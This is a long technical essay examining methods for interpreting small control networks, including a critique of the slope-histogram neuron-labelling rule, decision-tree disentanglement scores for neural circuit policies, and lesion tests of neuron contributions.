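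The arctangent turns each slope into an angle between −π/2 and π/2, so these two slopes become 0.46 and −0.79 radians. A histogram collects the angles, and the label depends on how many are positive and how many are negative.

For RGT, the motor neuron that turns the rover right, Hasani and colleagues reported these labels:

| Neuron | Role in the parking circuit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AVM | Start signal | Positive |
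| AVD | Upper interneuron | Positive |
| AVA | Command neuron that drives RGT | Positive |
| PVD | x coordinate | Negative |
| PLM | y coordinate | Negative |
| PVC | Upper interneuron | Negative |
| DVA | Upper interneuron | Switching |
| AVB | Command neuron for left turns | Switching |

The label for AVD agrees with the earlier reading by eye, in which its voltage was higher during right turns. The label for AVM is harder to reconcile, because Lechner and colleagues associated the start signal with the left turn that comes first. If that signal switched on once and stayed on, it would also move AVM on only one step of the episode, and the label would be based on a single slope.

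### A rule that gives two answers

Let P be the number of positive angles and N the number of negative ones. In both papers, a neuron's contribution is positive if P is more than half of N, negative if N is more than half of P, and switching otherwise. With 600 positive angles and 400 negative ones, the first two conditions hold, so the neuron is both a positive and a negative contributor.

The third label, switching, can almost never apply. It requires P to be at most N/2 and N to be at most P/2, so P must be at most P/4. This is possible only if P and N are both zero, meaning the pair has no positive or negative angles. That can happen if one of the neurons never changes its voltage.

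The captions in the 2018 supplement describe the same threshold, so this is not a misprint in one sentence. Reading "half" as half of P + N doesn't help either, because one count would then always exceed the threshold except in an exact tie. Hasani and colleagues labeled DVA and AVB as switching, so they must have used a different rule in practice or judged the histograms by eye.

A small correction, which appears in neither paper, makes the three labels exclusive: one count has to be more than twice the other.

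| P | N | Printed rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | Positive | Positive |
| 600 | 400 | Positive and negative | Switching |
| 400 | 600 | Positive and negative | Switching |
| 200 | 800 | Negative | Negative |

In effect, the correction classifies a neuron as switching whenever the printed rule gives it both labels, which is probably close to what Hasani and colleagues intended. A neuron then counts as a positive contributor only if more than two-thirds of its non-zero angles are positive, though this threshold is still arbitrary.

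### Successive points or all pairs

The main text of both papers describes slopes between successive points, but the supplement of Hasani and colleagues describes slopes between all pairs of points. The published parking histograms suggest successive points. A parking episode of 320 steps has 51,040 pairs, and plotting RGT against itself would put them all in a single bar, but the histograms' axes have no mark above 1,000.

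Choosing between successive points and all pairs of points can reverse a label. Suppose two traces have eleven points each. The first repeatedly rises by 2 millivolts and then falls by 1, while the second repeatedly falls by 1 and then rises by 2. Both rise by 5 millivolts overall, but they move in opposite directions at each of the ten steps. All ten slopes between successive points are therefore negative, and the corrected rule gives "negative". Among all 55 pairs of points, 37 slopes are positive, 10 are negative and 8 are flat or vertical, so the same rule gives "positive".

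Both answers are valid, because comparing successive points detects the ripple and comparing all pairs of points detects the trend. The second method is close to Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation. A label is of little use unless the reader knows which method it refers to.

### What the sign of an angle leaves out

An angle is positive if the two voltages moved in the same direction during a step and negative if they moved in opposite directions. The rule counts only these signs, so a change of 0.001 millivolts counts as much as a change of 20 millivolts. Both papers describe the method as computing the magnitude of a neuron's contribution, but the label contains no magnitude.

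The label also doesn't show the direction of influence. Swapping the axes turns a slope s into 1/s, which has the same sign, so AVB's label with respect to FWD is always the same as FWD's with respect to AVB, even though AVB sends the signal and FWD receives it. For the pendulum, Hasani and colleagues listed REV among the antagonistic contributors to FWD, although REV is an output neuron with no synapse onto FWD.

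Flat stretches cause a different problem. A sensory neuron such as PLM stays at −70 millivolts for as long as its variable is zero or below. If PLM is on the vertical axis, those steps have a slope of zero and count as neither agreement nor disagreement. If it is on the horizontal axis, computing the slope means dividing by zero. Most numerical software returns plus or minus infinity, depending on which way the other neuron moved, which makes the arctangent ±π/2. A motionless PLM would therefore count as agreeing with FWD whenever FWD rose. Hasani and colleagues don't explain how they treated these steps.

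A steady trend can also produce a label by itself. In the parking task, PVD carries the rover's x coordinate. If this coordinate rises on every step, the sign of each angle depends only on whether RGT is rising or falling. A negative label then means that RGT fell on many more steps than it rose, as it would if it rose quickly and decayed slowly. If the y coordinate, which PLM carries, also rises throughout, PLM must get the same label as PVD, which it did. The two negative labels may therefore have nothing to do with whether the coordinates hold back a right turn.

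### How a delay changes the label

Take two sine waves with the same period, the second lagging behind the first by φ, where φ is between 0 and π. When the first wave reaches its peak and starts to fall, the second goes on rising until its own peak. The waves therefore disagree for a stretch of length φ after every peak and again after every trough. That makes 2φ out of each cycle of 2π, so the share of steps on which they agree is

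1 − φ/π

Under the corrected rule, the label is positive for lags below π/3 (60 degrees) and negative for lags above 2π/3 (120 degrees). For lags in between, the label is switching, even though the relation between the two waves never changes.

An ordinary slow neuron, whose output y follows its input x according to τ · y′ = x − y, can easily cause such a lag. If the input is sin(ωt), where ω is 2π divided by the period, the output settles into a smaller, later sine wave:

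y = sin(ωt − φ) / √(1 + ω²τ²), with φ = arctan(ωτ)

| ωτ | Lag | Steps that agree | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 30° | 83% | Positive |
| 1 | 45° | 75% | Positive |
| 1.73 | 60° | 67% | Borderline |
| 3 | 72° | 60% | Switching |
| 10 | 84° | 53% | Switching |

Here x is the neuron's only input and always pushes it the same way. The rule still labels x as switching when ωτ exceeds √3 (about 1.73), which means the input's period is shorter than about 3.6τ. Two such neurons in a row double the lag, so when ωτ is above 1.73 in both, the rule labels a chain made entirely of excitatory synapses "negative".

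These numbers are within the range of the pendulum circuit. PVC's time constant can be as long as 0.71 seconds, and at that setting PVC lags more than 60 degrees behind any input with a period shorter than 2.6 seconds.

The pendulum labels look odd in this light. In the chain that Lechner and colleagues described, PLM's signal passes through PVC and then through AVB and FWD, which are both fast. PVC should then move almost in step with FWD, and PLM, on the far side of the slow neuron, should be the one that looks out of step. Hasani and colleagues found the reverse: PLM was a positive contributor to FWD, and PVC was positive only in certain phases. FWD may therefore have received most of PLM's signal by a faster route, with PVC holding the slow copy of the angle that the circuit needs to work out the pole's speed. (PLM's flat stretches make its own label less secure, so this is only a suggestion.)

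When the pole swings regularly, its speed runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of its angle. A neuron that carried the speed would therefore agree with any neuron that followed the angle on exactly half of the steps. The pair would count as switching under the rule, as would two unrelated neurons.

The published definition describes switching neurons as changing between agreement and opposition in distinct periods of the episode. A histogram can't show this because it discards the order of the steps. Listing the signs in order would help distinguish a real change of role, which produces long runs of agreement and then long runs of opposition, from a constant delay, which produces a short disagreement after every peak and trough.

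Sliding one trace along the other and computing the correlation at each shift would also help, because a fixed delay would appear as a peak at the matching shift. This is what cross-correlation normally means. The 2020 paper places its slopes in a "cross-correlation space", but it compares the traces only at zero shift.

### Time constants that change during an episode

In the worm circuit, the lag between two neurons can change even if the rhythm stays the same. A neuron's time constant is its capacitance divided by its total conductance, so the neuron responds faster when active senders open its synapses. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) called this a "liquid" time constant in *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*. In a standard continuous-time recurrent network, each neuron's time constant is fixed.

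For example, a neuron might have a capacitance of 0.1 farads, a leak of 1 siemens and one chemical synapse with a maximum strength of 3. Its time constant is 0.1/1 = 0.1 seconds when the synapse is shut and 0.1/(1 + 3) = 0.025 seconds when it is fully open. The next table shows what happens in between for a synapse with a steepness of 0.2. The last column shows how far the neuron would lag behind an input that repeats three times a second if the synapse stayed at that setting.

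| Sender's voltage | Synapse open | Time constant | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 0.2% | 0.099 s | 62° |
| −50 mV | 12% | 0.074 s | 54° |
| −40 mV | 50% | 0.040 s | 37° |
| −20 mV | 98% | 0.025 s | 26° |

The first row is classified as "switching" and the other three as "positive", although the wiring and parameters are the same in all four. If the synapse is excitatory, the receiving neuron also rises quickly while the sender is active and falls slowly afterwards, so the rule is applied to more falling steps than rising ones.

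The problem also arises outside the worm circuit. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) replaces the separate synapses with a single trainable function f of the inputs and the network's state. The effective time constant is then τ/(1 + τf), which stays between τ/(1 + τW) and τ, where W is the largest value f can take. The proof relies on f being a sigmoid, which is never negative. With τ = 0.1 and W = 3/0.1 = 30, the limits are 0.025 and 0.1 seconds, as in the example.

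Random search could set these speeds over a wide range. Capacitance could be from 0.001 to 1 farad and leak conductance from 0.05 to 5 siemens, so even without synapses, the time constant could be anything from 0.0002 to 20 seconds.

For a trained neuron, dividing the upper limit on the time constant by the lower one gives 1 + Σw/(G + Σŵ), where G is the leak conductance and w and ŵ are the strengths of the chemical synapses and gap junctions. The ratio therefore shows how strong the neuron's chemical synapses are compared with its constant conductances. These are the ratios from the ranges that Hasani and colleagues published:

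| Neuron | Pendulum | Mountain car | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVA | 2.6 | 13 | 2.6 |
| PVC | 17 | 2.7 | 28 |
| AVD | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| AVA | 1.6 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| AVB | 1.0 | 92 | 1.0 |
| FWD | 6.5 | 43 | 1.0 |

Hasani and colleagues wrote that upper interneurons, particularly DVA and PVC, changed their time constants much more than the other neurons, and connected this with switching between phases. The ratios support this for PVC in the pendulum and parking circuits, but not for DVA in the pendulum, where FWD has a wider range, or for the mountain car, where AVB and FWD have the widest. Measured in seconds, DVA does have the widest range in the mountain car, from 0.5 to 6.49, but the ratio better indicates how much a synapse can speed up a neuron.

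AVB in the parking circuit has a ratio of 1.0 because both of its limits are 2.95 seconds. AVB drives left turns, so one would expect it to oppose RGT, but its label was "switching". The delay could explain this label. Although parking is a single manoeuvre rather than a regular rhythm, a neuron this slow keeps rising long after its input starts to fall. AVB could still be rising from the left turn when the right turn began, and its steps would then agree with RGT's for a while.

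The ranges also imply that PVC would have weakly followed the fast undulations that Lechner and colleagues saw in its pendulum trace. For a ripple that repeats five times a second, PVC's voltage would move 4 to 59 percent as much as that of a neuron with no delay, depending on how open its synapses were. The figure for FWD is at least 99.7 percent. The plot's rescaling could hide this difference, but a simpler possibility is that the plot and the ranges come from different circuits, since the team trained twelve for the pendulum.

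### Neurons that follow the same pole

Even if the rule were corrected, the delays removed and every time constant known, the labels would not show which neurons contribute to the action, because all the neurons are part of one feedback loop. The pole's angle determines the voltages of PLM and AVM, their signals spread through the interneurons, the motor neurons move the cart, and the cart's movement changes the angle. Every trace therefore contains some version of the pole's swing, and two traces can move together without either neuron affecting the other. For instance, the traces of FWD and REV can move in opposite directions simply because both follow the pole.

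The most extreme case is a neuron with no effect at all, which the search could have produced by setting synapse strengths to zero. For example, an interneuron might receive PLM's signal but have zero strength on all its outgoing synapses. Suppose its voltage follows the pole with a lag of 20 degrees, while FWD's follows with a lag of 10. The two are 10 degrees apart, so they agree on 94 percent of steps, and the rule classifies the interneuron as a positive contributor, even though removing it would not change any other voltage in the circuit.

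The opposite error is also possible. If AVB keeps the rover moving forward by holding a steady voltage, it has no slopes to count, even though removing it would stop the rover.

In the mountain car task, the shared input is a single rhythm, so a label mostly reflects a neuron's timing within the car's swing. Two imaginary circuits show how misleading that can be. Both push the car in the direction it is already moving, so FWD rises and falls with the car's velocity to the right. In the first circuit, FWD gets this signal from ALM, which carries that velocity. In the second, FWD gets it from AVM, which carries positions to the left, through two slow neurons that each add a lag of 45 degrees. Position to the right lags velocity by a quarter of a cycle. AVM's signal has the opposite sign, and the two slow neurons delay it by another quarter of a cycle, which brings it back into step with the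 velocity.

Apart from the flat stretches in the sensory neurons' traces, FWD's trace has the same timing in both circuits. ALM is therefore labelled "positive" and AVM "switching" in both, even though in the second circuit the signal comes only from AVM and ALM does nothing. A longer recording would repeat the same pattern. Comparing each trace with the car's position and velocity would show the shared rhythm directly, but it would not distinguish the circuits either. Disabling ALM would distinguish them, because the first circuit would lose the timing of its pushes while the second would drive the car as before.

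## Tying each neuron's activity to the state of the task

The slope rule relates neurons only to one another, so even a correct label doesn't tell us what a neuron responds to. A description such as "AVD is active when the pole leans left and is still falling" is more useful, because it is about the task and anyone can check it against a recording. Wang, Xiao and colleagues automated the search for such descriptions in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022). In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023), they added a measure of how long the descriptions are and a small test of whether people can use them. They studied six kinds of network, including the neural circuit policy, but not the worm circuit.

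### From activity to rules and back

The state of a task is a list of physical quantities that describe it at one moment, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The controller may not receive these quantities directly. In the driving task, it receives camera images, while the state includes the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane.

Wang and colleagues ran each trained controller for 100 episodes and recorded the state at every step, along with the activity of the neurons they wanted to explain. For each neuron, they then fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity through a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one state variable with a threshold. The fitting program chooses the variable and threshold that best separate high activity from low, then repeats this within each of the two groups. The answers along one path through the tree, joined by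 "and", form a rule about the state. They limited each path to three questions, so a neuron could have at most eight rules, and required each rule to cover at least 10 percent of the recorded steps.

Here is an invented example for a pendulum, with clockwise as the positive direction and activity on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Angle | Angular velocity | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.08 |
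| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.12 |
| −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The best first question is whether the velocity is above 0. For the four steps where it is, the best next question is whether the angle is above 0. Two thresholds therefore give three rules:

- velocity at most 0: average activity 0.1
- velocity above 0 and angle at most 0: average activity 0.5
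- velocity above 0 and angle above 0: average activity 0.9

On a real robot, the state may be unknown even when the neurons' activity is available. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second tree that works backwards, from a neuron's activity to the rule that applies. In the example, it would learn to split the activity at 0.3 and 0.7. An activity of 0.85 would mean that the pendulum is to the right of vertical and turning clockwise.

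A tree can also describe the delayed responses that make the slope rule unreliable. The activity of a slow neuron that follows the angle also depends on the angular velocity, and a tree can use both variables. In the worm circuit, a tree for PVC with a threshold on the pole's angular velocity would be evidence that PVC encodes the pole's speed. The published traces don't show whether it does.

### Three scores for a network

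Wang and colleagues used three scores to measure how "disentangled" a network is, meaning the degree to which each neuron tracks one thing and different neurons track different things.

The variance score measures how steady a neuron's activity is while one rule applies:

variance = average over neurons and rules of Var(z / Z)

Here z is the neuron's activity, Z is its range, and the variance is over the steps at which the rule applies. A lower score is better. In the example, activity differs by 0.02 from its average under each rule, so with Z set to 1 the score is 0.02², or 0.0004.

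This score has no baseline. The variance over all six steps of the example is 0.107, so the rules account for nearly all of it. But a neuron whose activity hardly changes for most of an episode could get a low score even if the rules explain nothing.

The other two scores use mutual information, I(z; P), where P is whether a given rule applies at a step. The entropy H(P) is the uncertainty about P before observing the neuron. It is 1 bit for a rule that applies half the time and less for any other rule. In both formulas, I′ is mutual information corrected for overlapping rules.

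The mutual information gap compares the neuron that carries the most information about a rule with the runner-up:

gap = average over rules of [ I(z_best; P) − I′(z_next; P) ] / H(P)

A large gap means that one neuron stands out as the one that tracks the rule.

Modularity starts from the neuron instead. Let P* be the rule about which the neuron carries the most information, and let K be the number of rules from all the neurons together:

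modularity = average over neurons of 1 − Σ I′(z; P)² / [ (K − 1) · I(z; P*)² ]

The sum covers every rule except P*. A neuron that carries information about only one rule scores 1. The formula averages over so many rules that nearly all networks score close to 1, and the published values all lie between 0.87 and 0.99.

### Correcting for rules that overlap

Suppose a neuron tracks only the direction in which the pendulum turns. Its tree has two rules, "velocity at most 0" and "velocity above 0", and exactly one applies at any moment. The neuron carries full information about both rules, so without a correction its modularity would be lowered as if it tracked two things.

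The correction counts only what the neuron adds once one already knows whether another rule, Q, applies:

I′(z; P) = I(z; P | Q) = I(z; P) − I(P; Q) + I(P; Q | z)

Modularity uses the neuron's own best rule, P*, as Q. Whether "velocity at most 0" applies determines whether "velocity above 0" does, so I′ is 0 and the neuron gets its full score. The gap uses the runner-up's best rule as Q.

The last term in the formula is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound, max(0, I(z; P) − I(P; Q)). Wang and colleagues used this bound because, they explain, the exact value requires a probability distribution that is normally inaccessible. However, they had recorded the state and the activity at every step and had already sorted the activity into bins, so they could have estimated the distribution by counting. Both scores subtract I′, so an I′ that is too low makes a network look more disentangled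 than it is.

The correction also stops the gap from showing when two neurons do the same job, a problem the papers don't discuss. If two neurons are exact copies that both follow the direction of turning, neither stands out, so the uncorrected gap for "velocity above 0" is 0, as it should be. But the runner-up's best rule is this same rule or its opposite. The runner-up's I′ is therefore 0, and the corrected gap is 1, the highest possible value.

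### What the rules described

The six architectures were a fully connected network, two gated recurrent networks (the LSTM and the simpler GRU), and three networks built on differential equations: the ODE-RNN, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) and the neural circuit policy. Wang and colleagues gave them similar numbers of neurons and analysed one layer of each, which had four neurons in the pendulum task, ten in HalfCheetah and eight in driving. In the neural circuit policy, they analysed the command neurons and fitted no trees to the interneurons, although Hasani and colleagues had concluded that most of the worm circuit's processing takes place in interneurons.

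The pendulum here has no cart. It hangs from a fixed joint, and the controller twists the joint to bring the pendulum upright and keep it there. Wang and colleagues trained each architecture five times from different random starting points. They found that the neurons roughly divided the state space into quadrants, according to the signs of the angle and the velocity. These are the thresholds in the rules they printed for a neural circuit policy:

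| Command neuron | Velocity thresholds | Angle thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | None |
| 1 | None | −0.07 and 0.27 |
| 2 | 4.80 | −1.27 and 1.66, when velocity is at most 4.80 |
| 3 | −0.33 and 0.44 | −1.31 and 1.44, when velocity is above 0.44 |

Neurons 0 and 1 each make one of the cuts, so both are needed to identify a quadrant. Neuron 3 is more specialised. When the pendulum turns clockwise, its rules distinguish between hanging low on the left, hanging low on the right and being near the top, but a single rule covers every angle when it turns the other way. Wang and colleagues saw similar divisions in the other architectures.

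Wang and colleagues again trained each architecture five times on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. In a neural circuit policy, command neuron 7 followed the stride, and its rules separated the ground phase from the air phase using the angle of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin. Command neuron 3 was most active when a front foot touched down too early or the body flipped forward, which the researchers describe as potential failures. They suggest that monitoring such a neuron could help detect failures.

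To test this, they compared the reward for forward movement after each kind of step with the reward after all other steps:

| | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "early touchdown" | 5.405 | 5.414 | 6.048 | 6.730 |
| After all other steps | 6.235 | 6.233 | 6.031 | 5.813 |
| After "forward flip" | 7.145 | 6.431 | 5.392 | 4.998 |
| After all other steps | 5.360 | 5.794 | 6.425 | 6.664 |

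In their interpretation, an early touchdown brakes the runner at once, while a flip first throws the body forward and then leaves it in a bad position.

We can also work out from the table how often each situation occurred. The average of a situation's two rows, weighted by how often each applied, must equal the runner's overall average reward, which is the same at every delay. This holds if "early touchdown" occurred on about 24 percent of steps and "forward flip" on about 38 percent, with an overall average of about 6.03 points per step. A runner that spent 62 percent of its time tripping and flipping would be very unlikely to earn the normal reward for this architecture. The two rules more likely describe ordinary phases of a stride in which the body regularly speeds up and slows down. That would also explain why the reward is above average four steps after an "early touchdown".

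The tree settings made rare failures hard to find because each rule had to cover at least 10 percent of the steps. No rule could single out a fall that happened once in a hundred steps.

The driving networks learned to stay in a lane by training on about 200,000 camera images, each paired with the correct controls. Wang and colleagues tested them in VISTA, a simulator that generates camera views from recordings of real roads. The state variables included speed, heading, road curvature, distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the lane. One neuron in the neural circuit policy made finer distinctions when the car was to the right of the lane centre than when it was to the left.

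### How the architectures scored

The next table compares the neural circuit policy with the best of the other five architectures on each measure.

| Measure | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (lower is better) | 0.0240; LSTM 0.0216 | 0.0107; LSTM 0.0108 | 0.0068; fully connected 0.0124 |
| Information gap | 0.365; ODE-RNN 0.306 | 0.216; ODE-RNN 0.188 | 0.390; LSTM 0.195 |
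| Modularity | 0.955; fully connected 0.941 | 0.979; GRU 0.971 | 0.977; LSTM 0.985 |
| Rules per neuron | 3.45; CfC 4.70 | 3.94; LSTM 5.62 | 4.12; GRU 3.88 |

The neural circuit policy has the largest information gap in all three tasks, and in driving its gap is twice that of the next best architecture. The driving result is the strongest in the study, but it appears to come from a single trained network per architecture. It is reported without standard deviations, and the average numbers of rules are all multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding, as they would be for one layer of eight neurons. In HalfCheetah, which had five runs, the policy's lead of 0.028 is smaller than the standard deviation of either score.

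The pendulum ranking also depends on the tree settings. When Wang and colleagues required each rule to cover 20 percent of the steps instead of 10, the fully connected network came first with a gap of 0.380, against 0.343 for the neural circuit policy. Modularity is even less dependable, since the GRU's pendulum score is 0.910 in the main results and 0.955 in the appendix, although the settings should be the same.

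Two of the five authors, Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus, had helped create the neural circuit policy, so they had an interest in its doing well on scores that their own team had adapted. That is a good reason for others to repeat the comparison. A repeat could also include sparse versions of the other networks, because the neural circuit policy has far fewer connections than a fully connected network, and having fewer inputs to each neuron could be enough to produce simpler rules.

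Recovering the rules from activity alone, as a robot without access to the state would have to, worked poorly. Wang and colleagues found that the true state satisfied a share of the recovered rule's conditions ranging from 0.24 to 0.47 in the pendulum, 0.48 to 0.59 in HalfCheetah and 0.52 to 0.62 in driving. Guessing each condition at random would give 0.5. Some of the shortfall may come from the calculation, because the printed formula treats every condition as "at most" and would count a correct "above" as wrong.

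They also measured how often the rules recovered from different neurons contradicted one another, such as "velocity at most 3" from one neuron and "velocity at least 4" from another. In the pendulum task, this rate was 0.51 for the LSTM and 0.20 for the neural circuit policy. At any moment the true state satisfies one rule in every tree, so those rules are compatible, and contradictions can arise only when the second tree recovers the wrong rule. One explanation they offer, that the neurons failed to learn compatible strategies, therefore can't be right.

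### Scores, short explanations and human understanding

A disentangled network is useful only if people find it easier to understand. Wang and colleagues used the size of the explanation as a proxy for understanding and measured it in three ways: the number of rules per neuron, the number of conditions per rule, and the number of different variables that the rules introduce, which they call "cognitive chunks". They then calculated rank correlations between these measures and the three scores, choosing the signs so that a positive value means better scores go with shorter explanations.

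| Score | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Information gap | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Modularity | −0.11 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

The researchers concluded that only the information gap consistently tracks the size of the explanation. The pendulum results support this, but in HalfCheetah the variance score tracks it about as well.

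The published modularity figures for the driving task are inconsistent. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of the six networks reproduces the printed values for variance and the information gap, but gives 0.77 to 0.83 for modularity, higher than for the gap. Either the printed correlations or the printed modularity scores are wrong. With only six networks, the correlations could also plausibly be due to chance. A random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.66 about 9 percent of the time and 0.77 about 5 percent of the time.

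Part of the correlation probably comes from the method itself, since the scores and the explanation sizes are derived from the same trees. In the pendulum task, raising the minimum coverage of a rule from 1 to 20 percent limits how many rules a tree can have. It also raised the information gap for five of the six architectures, although only the trees had changed. Smaller trees can therefore produce both a shorter explanation and a larger gap.

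The idea of using size as a stand-in for understanding comes from experiments with people. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked participants to apply hand-written rules about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. New concepts affected performance more than repeated variables did. But a cognitive chunk in that study was a newly defined combination of conditions, such as a name for "rainy and grumpy", whereas Wang and colleagues count plain variables such as angle. It is uncertain whether the finding applies to plain variables or to robots. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes using the time and memory a computer needs to run the policy instead of size.

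Wang and colleagues ran one small test with people, in the driving task. Ten participants saw a camera image and the rules that applied, then chose which of two steering angles, always in opposite directions, the network would produce. They chose correctly 64.8 percent of the time with rules from the neural circuit policy and 60.3 percent with rules from the other networks.

Since guessing would give 50 percent, Wang and colleagues concluded that the rules help. But the participants could also see the road, and anyone who sees a left bend can guess that the car will steer left. No questions showed the image alone, so we can't tell how much the rules helped beyond what people could see for themselves. The difference between the two sets of rules, 4.5 percentage points, is smaller than either standard deviation (6.5 and 5.3 points). Wang and colleagues call the test minimal and ask for more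 rigorous studies.

### Where the "true" factors come from

Researchers first developed scores like the information gap for networks that process images, where the true factors are known in advance. If a programmer generates pictures of objects in different colours and shapes, one can check whether one neuron tracks colour and another tracks shape. A control task has no factors known in advance, so Wang and colleagues used the rules from the neurons' own trees as the factors and scored the same neurons against them.

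This makes the scores partly circular. If the controller spreads an important strategy over several neurons in a way that no single tree can capture, the strategy never becomes a factor, and the network's score doesn't fall. A network whose neurons each track something simple and useless can score very well. The six architectures are also scored against different sets of factors, so a larger gap may mean only that a network's factors were easier to separate. Scoring every network against the pooled rules from all six would make the comparison fairer.

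People also choose the state variables. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation because the chosen variables may not be enough to express what the network has learned. In driving, a neuron that responded to shadows on the road would look like noise, since no variable describes shadows.

The other limitation Wang and colleagues state is that each rule covers a single time step, so a rule can't express "the pole has been falling for half a second" or "turn right after the second checkpoint". The method is therefore weakest for neurons that store information from earlier in the episode, and storing such information is the main reason to use a recurrent network. They suggest replacing the rules with temporal logic, which can express order and duration, or with decision trees that take time into account.

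### Neurons with good rules and no effect

Even a perfect rule shows only that a neuron's activity correlates with some part of the state. The slope rule would label the interneuron with no working outputs a positive contributor, and a tree could also fit its activity very well, because its voltage tracks the pole as closely as any other neuron's.

The driving network had real neurons of this kind. Wang and colleagues read the rules of its eight command neurons and picked out three that seemed unimportant for staying in the lane. Neurons 3 and 4 mainly followed the car's speed, and neuron 7 had no rules at all, because its activity was not related closely enough to any state variable. They then removed each of the eight neurons in turn and measured the share of the route that the car completed without a crash:

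| Removed neuron | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share completed | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The car completed the whole route with all eight neurons, so the three predictions were right. The predictions depended on a person's judgement that speed matters little for keeping to a lane, which is not part of any of the three scores. The car drove equally well without neuron 3, which has sensible rules, or neuron 7, which has none.

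## Testing trace explanations by silencing neurons

Wang and colleagues guessed from the rules of neuron 3 that the car could keep to its lane without it, but they had to remove the neuron to find out. "AVD passes the pole's lean on to AVA" is also a claim about cause and effect. If it is true, AVA will respond less to the lean when AVD can't vary. This can't be tested with a recording of a normal episode, because all the neurons follow the same pole. Setting AVD's voltage directly stops it from depending on the pole, so any difference from a normal episode with the same starting position must come from the change to AVD.

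Silencing neurons, which neuroscientists call lesioning, can also show how closely a model matches the animal it imitates. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes networks that other researchers evolved to reproduce the way *C. elegans* gets used to repeated touches. Lesions to corresponding interneurons disturbed this habituation in similar ways in the networks and in real worms. The sensory neurons matched less well until the researchers revised the model to simulate how the network develops.

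### Zero, average or noise

The result of a lesion depends on what replaces the neuron's normal output. Suppose two neurons, a and b, determine a controller's push:

push = a + b − 0.8

Neuron a stays at 0.8. Neuron b is +0.5 when the pole leans right and −0.5 when it leans left, and the pole leans each way half the time.

| Lesion | Push when the pole leans right | Push when it leans left |
|---|---|---|
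| None | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| a set to 0 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| a fixed at its average, 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| b set to 0, which is also its average | 0 | 0 |
| b replaced by its value at a random step | +0.5 or −0.5 | +0.5 or −0.5 |

Neuron a looks essential when it is set to zero, because the controller then always pushes the cart left, but it looks irrelevant when it is fixed at its average, because nothing changes. Both results are correct, since the controller needs the constant 0.8 but a carries no information about the pole. Changing the −0.8 in the formula to 0 would make the neuron unnecessary.

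An information lesion removes only the information that a neuron's variation carries to the rest of the network. This can be done by fixing the neuron at its average or by replacing its output with noise, and the two methods can also give different results. With b at its average the cart gets no push, but with random values half of the pushes go the wrong way, which could bring the pole down sooner. The average can also be a value that the neuron never produces. For example, a neuron that is on (1) for 40 percent of the steps and off (0) for the rest has an average of 0.4.

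In the worm circuit, an experimenter can shut a neuron's chemical synapses almost completely by holding the neuron at −90 millivolts. Setting its output to zero would be a serious mistake, because at 0 millivolts the synapses are 99.97 percent open if their steepness is 0.2, and the neuron would send at nearly full strength. The experimenter has to delete any gap junction, because it pulls the neighbouring neuron towards whatever voltage the experimenter chooses.

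Which connections the lesion cuts also matters. Ruppin distinguishes cutting a neuron's incoming connections from cutting its outgoing ones. A worm neuron without inputs would settle at its resting voltage and keep sending a constant signal, while one without outputs would keep following the pole but have no effect.

Keinan, Meilijson and Ruppin (2003), in *Controlled analysis of neurocontrollers with informational lesioning*, note that the contributions measured in evolved controllers had depended strongly on the type of lesion. The best type of lesion depends on the question. In the pendulum circuit, for example, the published time constants are not enough to tell whether REV competes with FWD or stays almost constant. Holding REV at its average voltage would test this, because the circuit would balance the pole as well as before only if REV's variation did not matter.

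### Predicting a lesion's effect from activity

If recordings showed which neurons mattered, researchers would have less need for lesions. Benson, Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Neural reuse in multifunctional neural networks for control tasks*, tested two ways of predicting a neuron's contribution from its activity. They built feed-forward networks that could each perform three tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and walking on one leg. They then used information lesions on individual neurons to measure each one's contribution to each task.

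One of the two predictors was variability, which is how much a neuron's output changes during the task. Neuroscientists often assume that a neuron whose activity departs from its baseline is involved in what the animal is doing. The other predictor was mutual information, which measures how much knowing the neuron's output reduces uncertainty about another quantity. Benson and colleagues found that mutual information was the better predictor.

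An example shows why variability can fail. Neuron A is at 0.51 when the pole leans right and 0.49 when it leans left. Neuron B is at 1 when the cart is right of centre and 0 when it is left of centre. Suppose the pole leans each way half the time, regardless of the cart's position.

| | Variance | Information about the pole's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.0001 | 1 bit |
| Neuron B | 0.25 | 0 bits |

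B's variance is 2,500 times A's, but only A can help the controller decide which way to push to keep the pole up. The controller can still use A's small changes, because an outgoing weight of 50 would turn the difference of 0.02 into a difference of 1. Multiplying an output by a constant changes its variance but not its mutual information with the pole.

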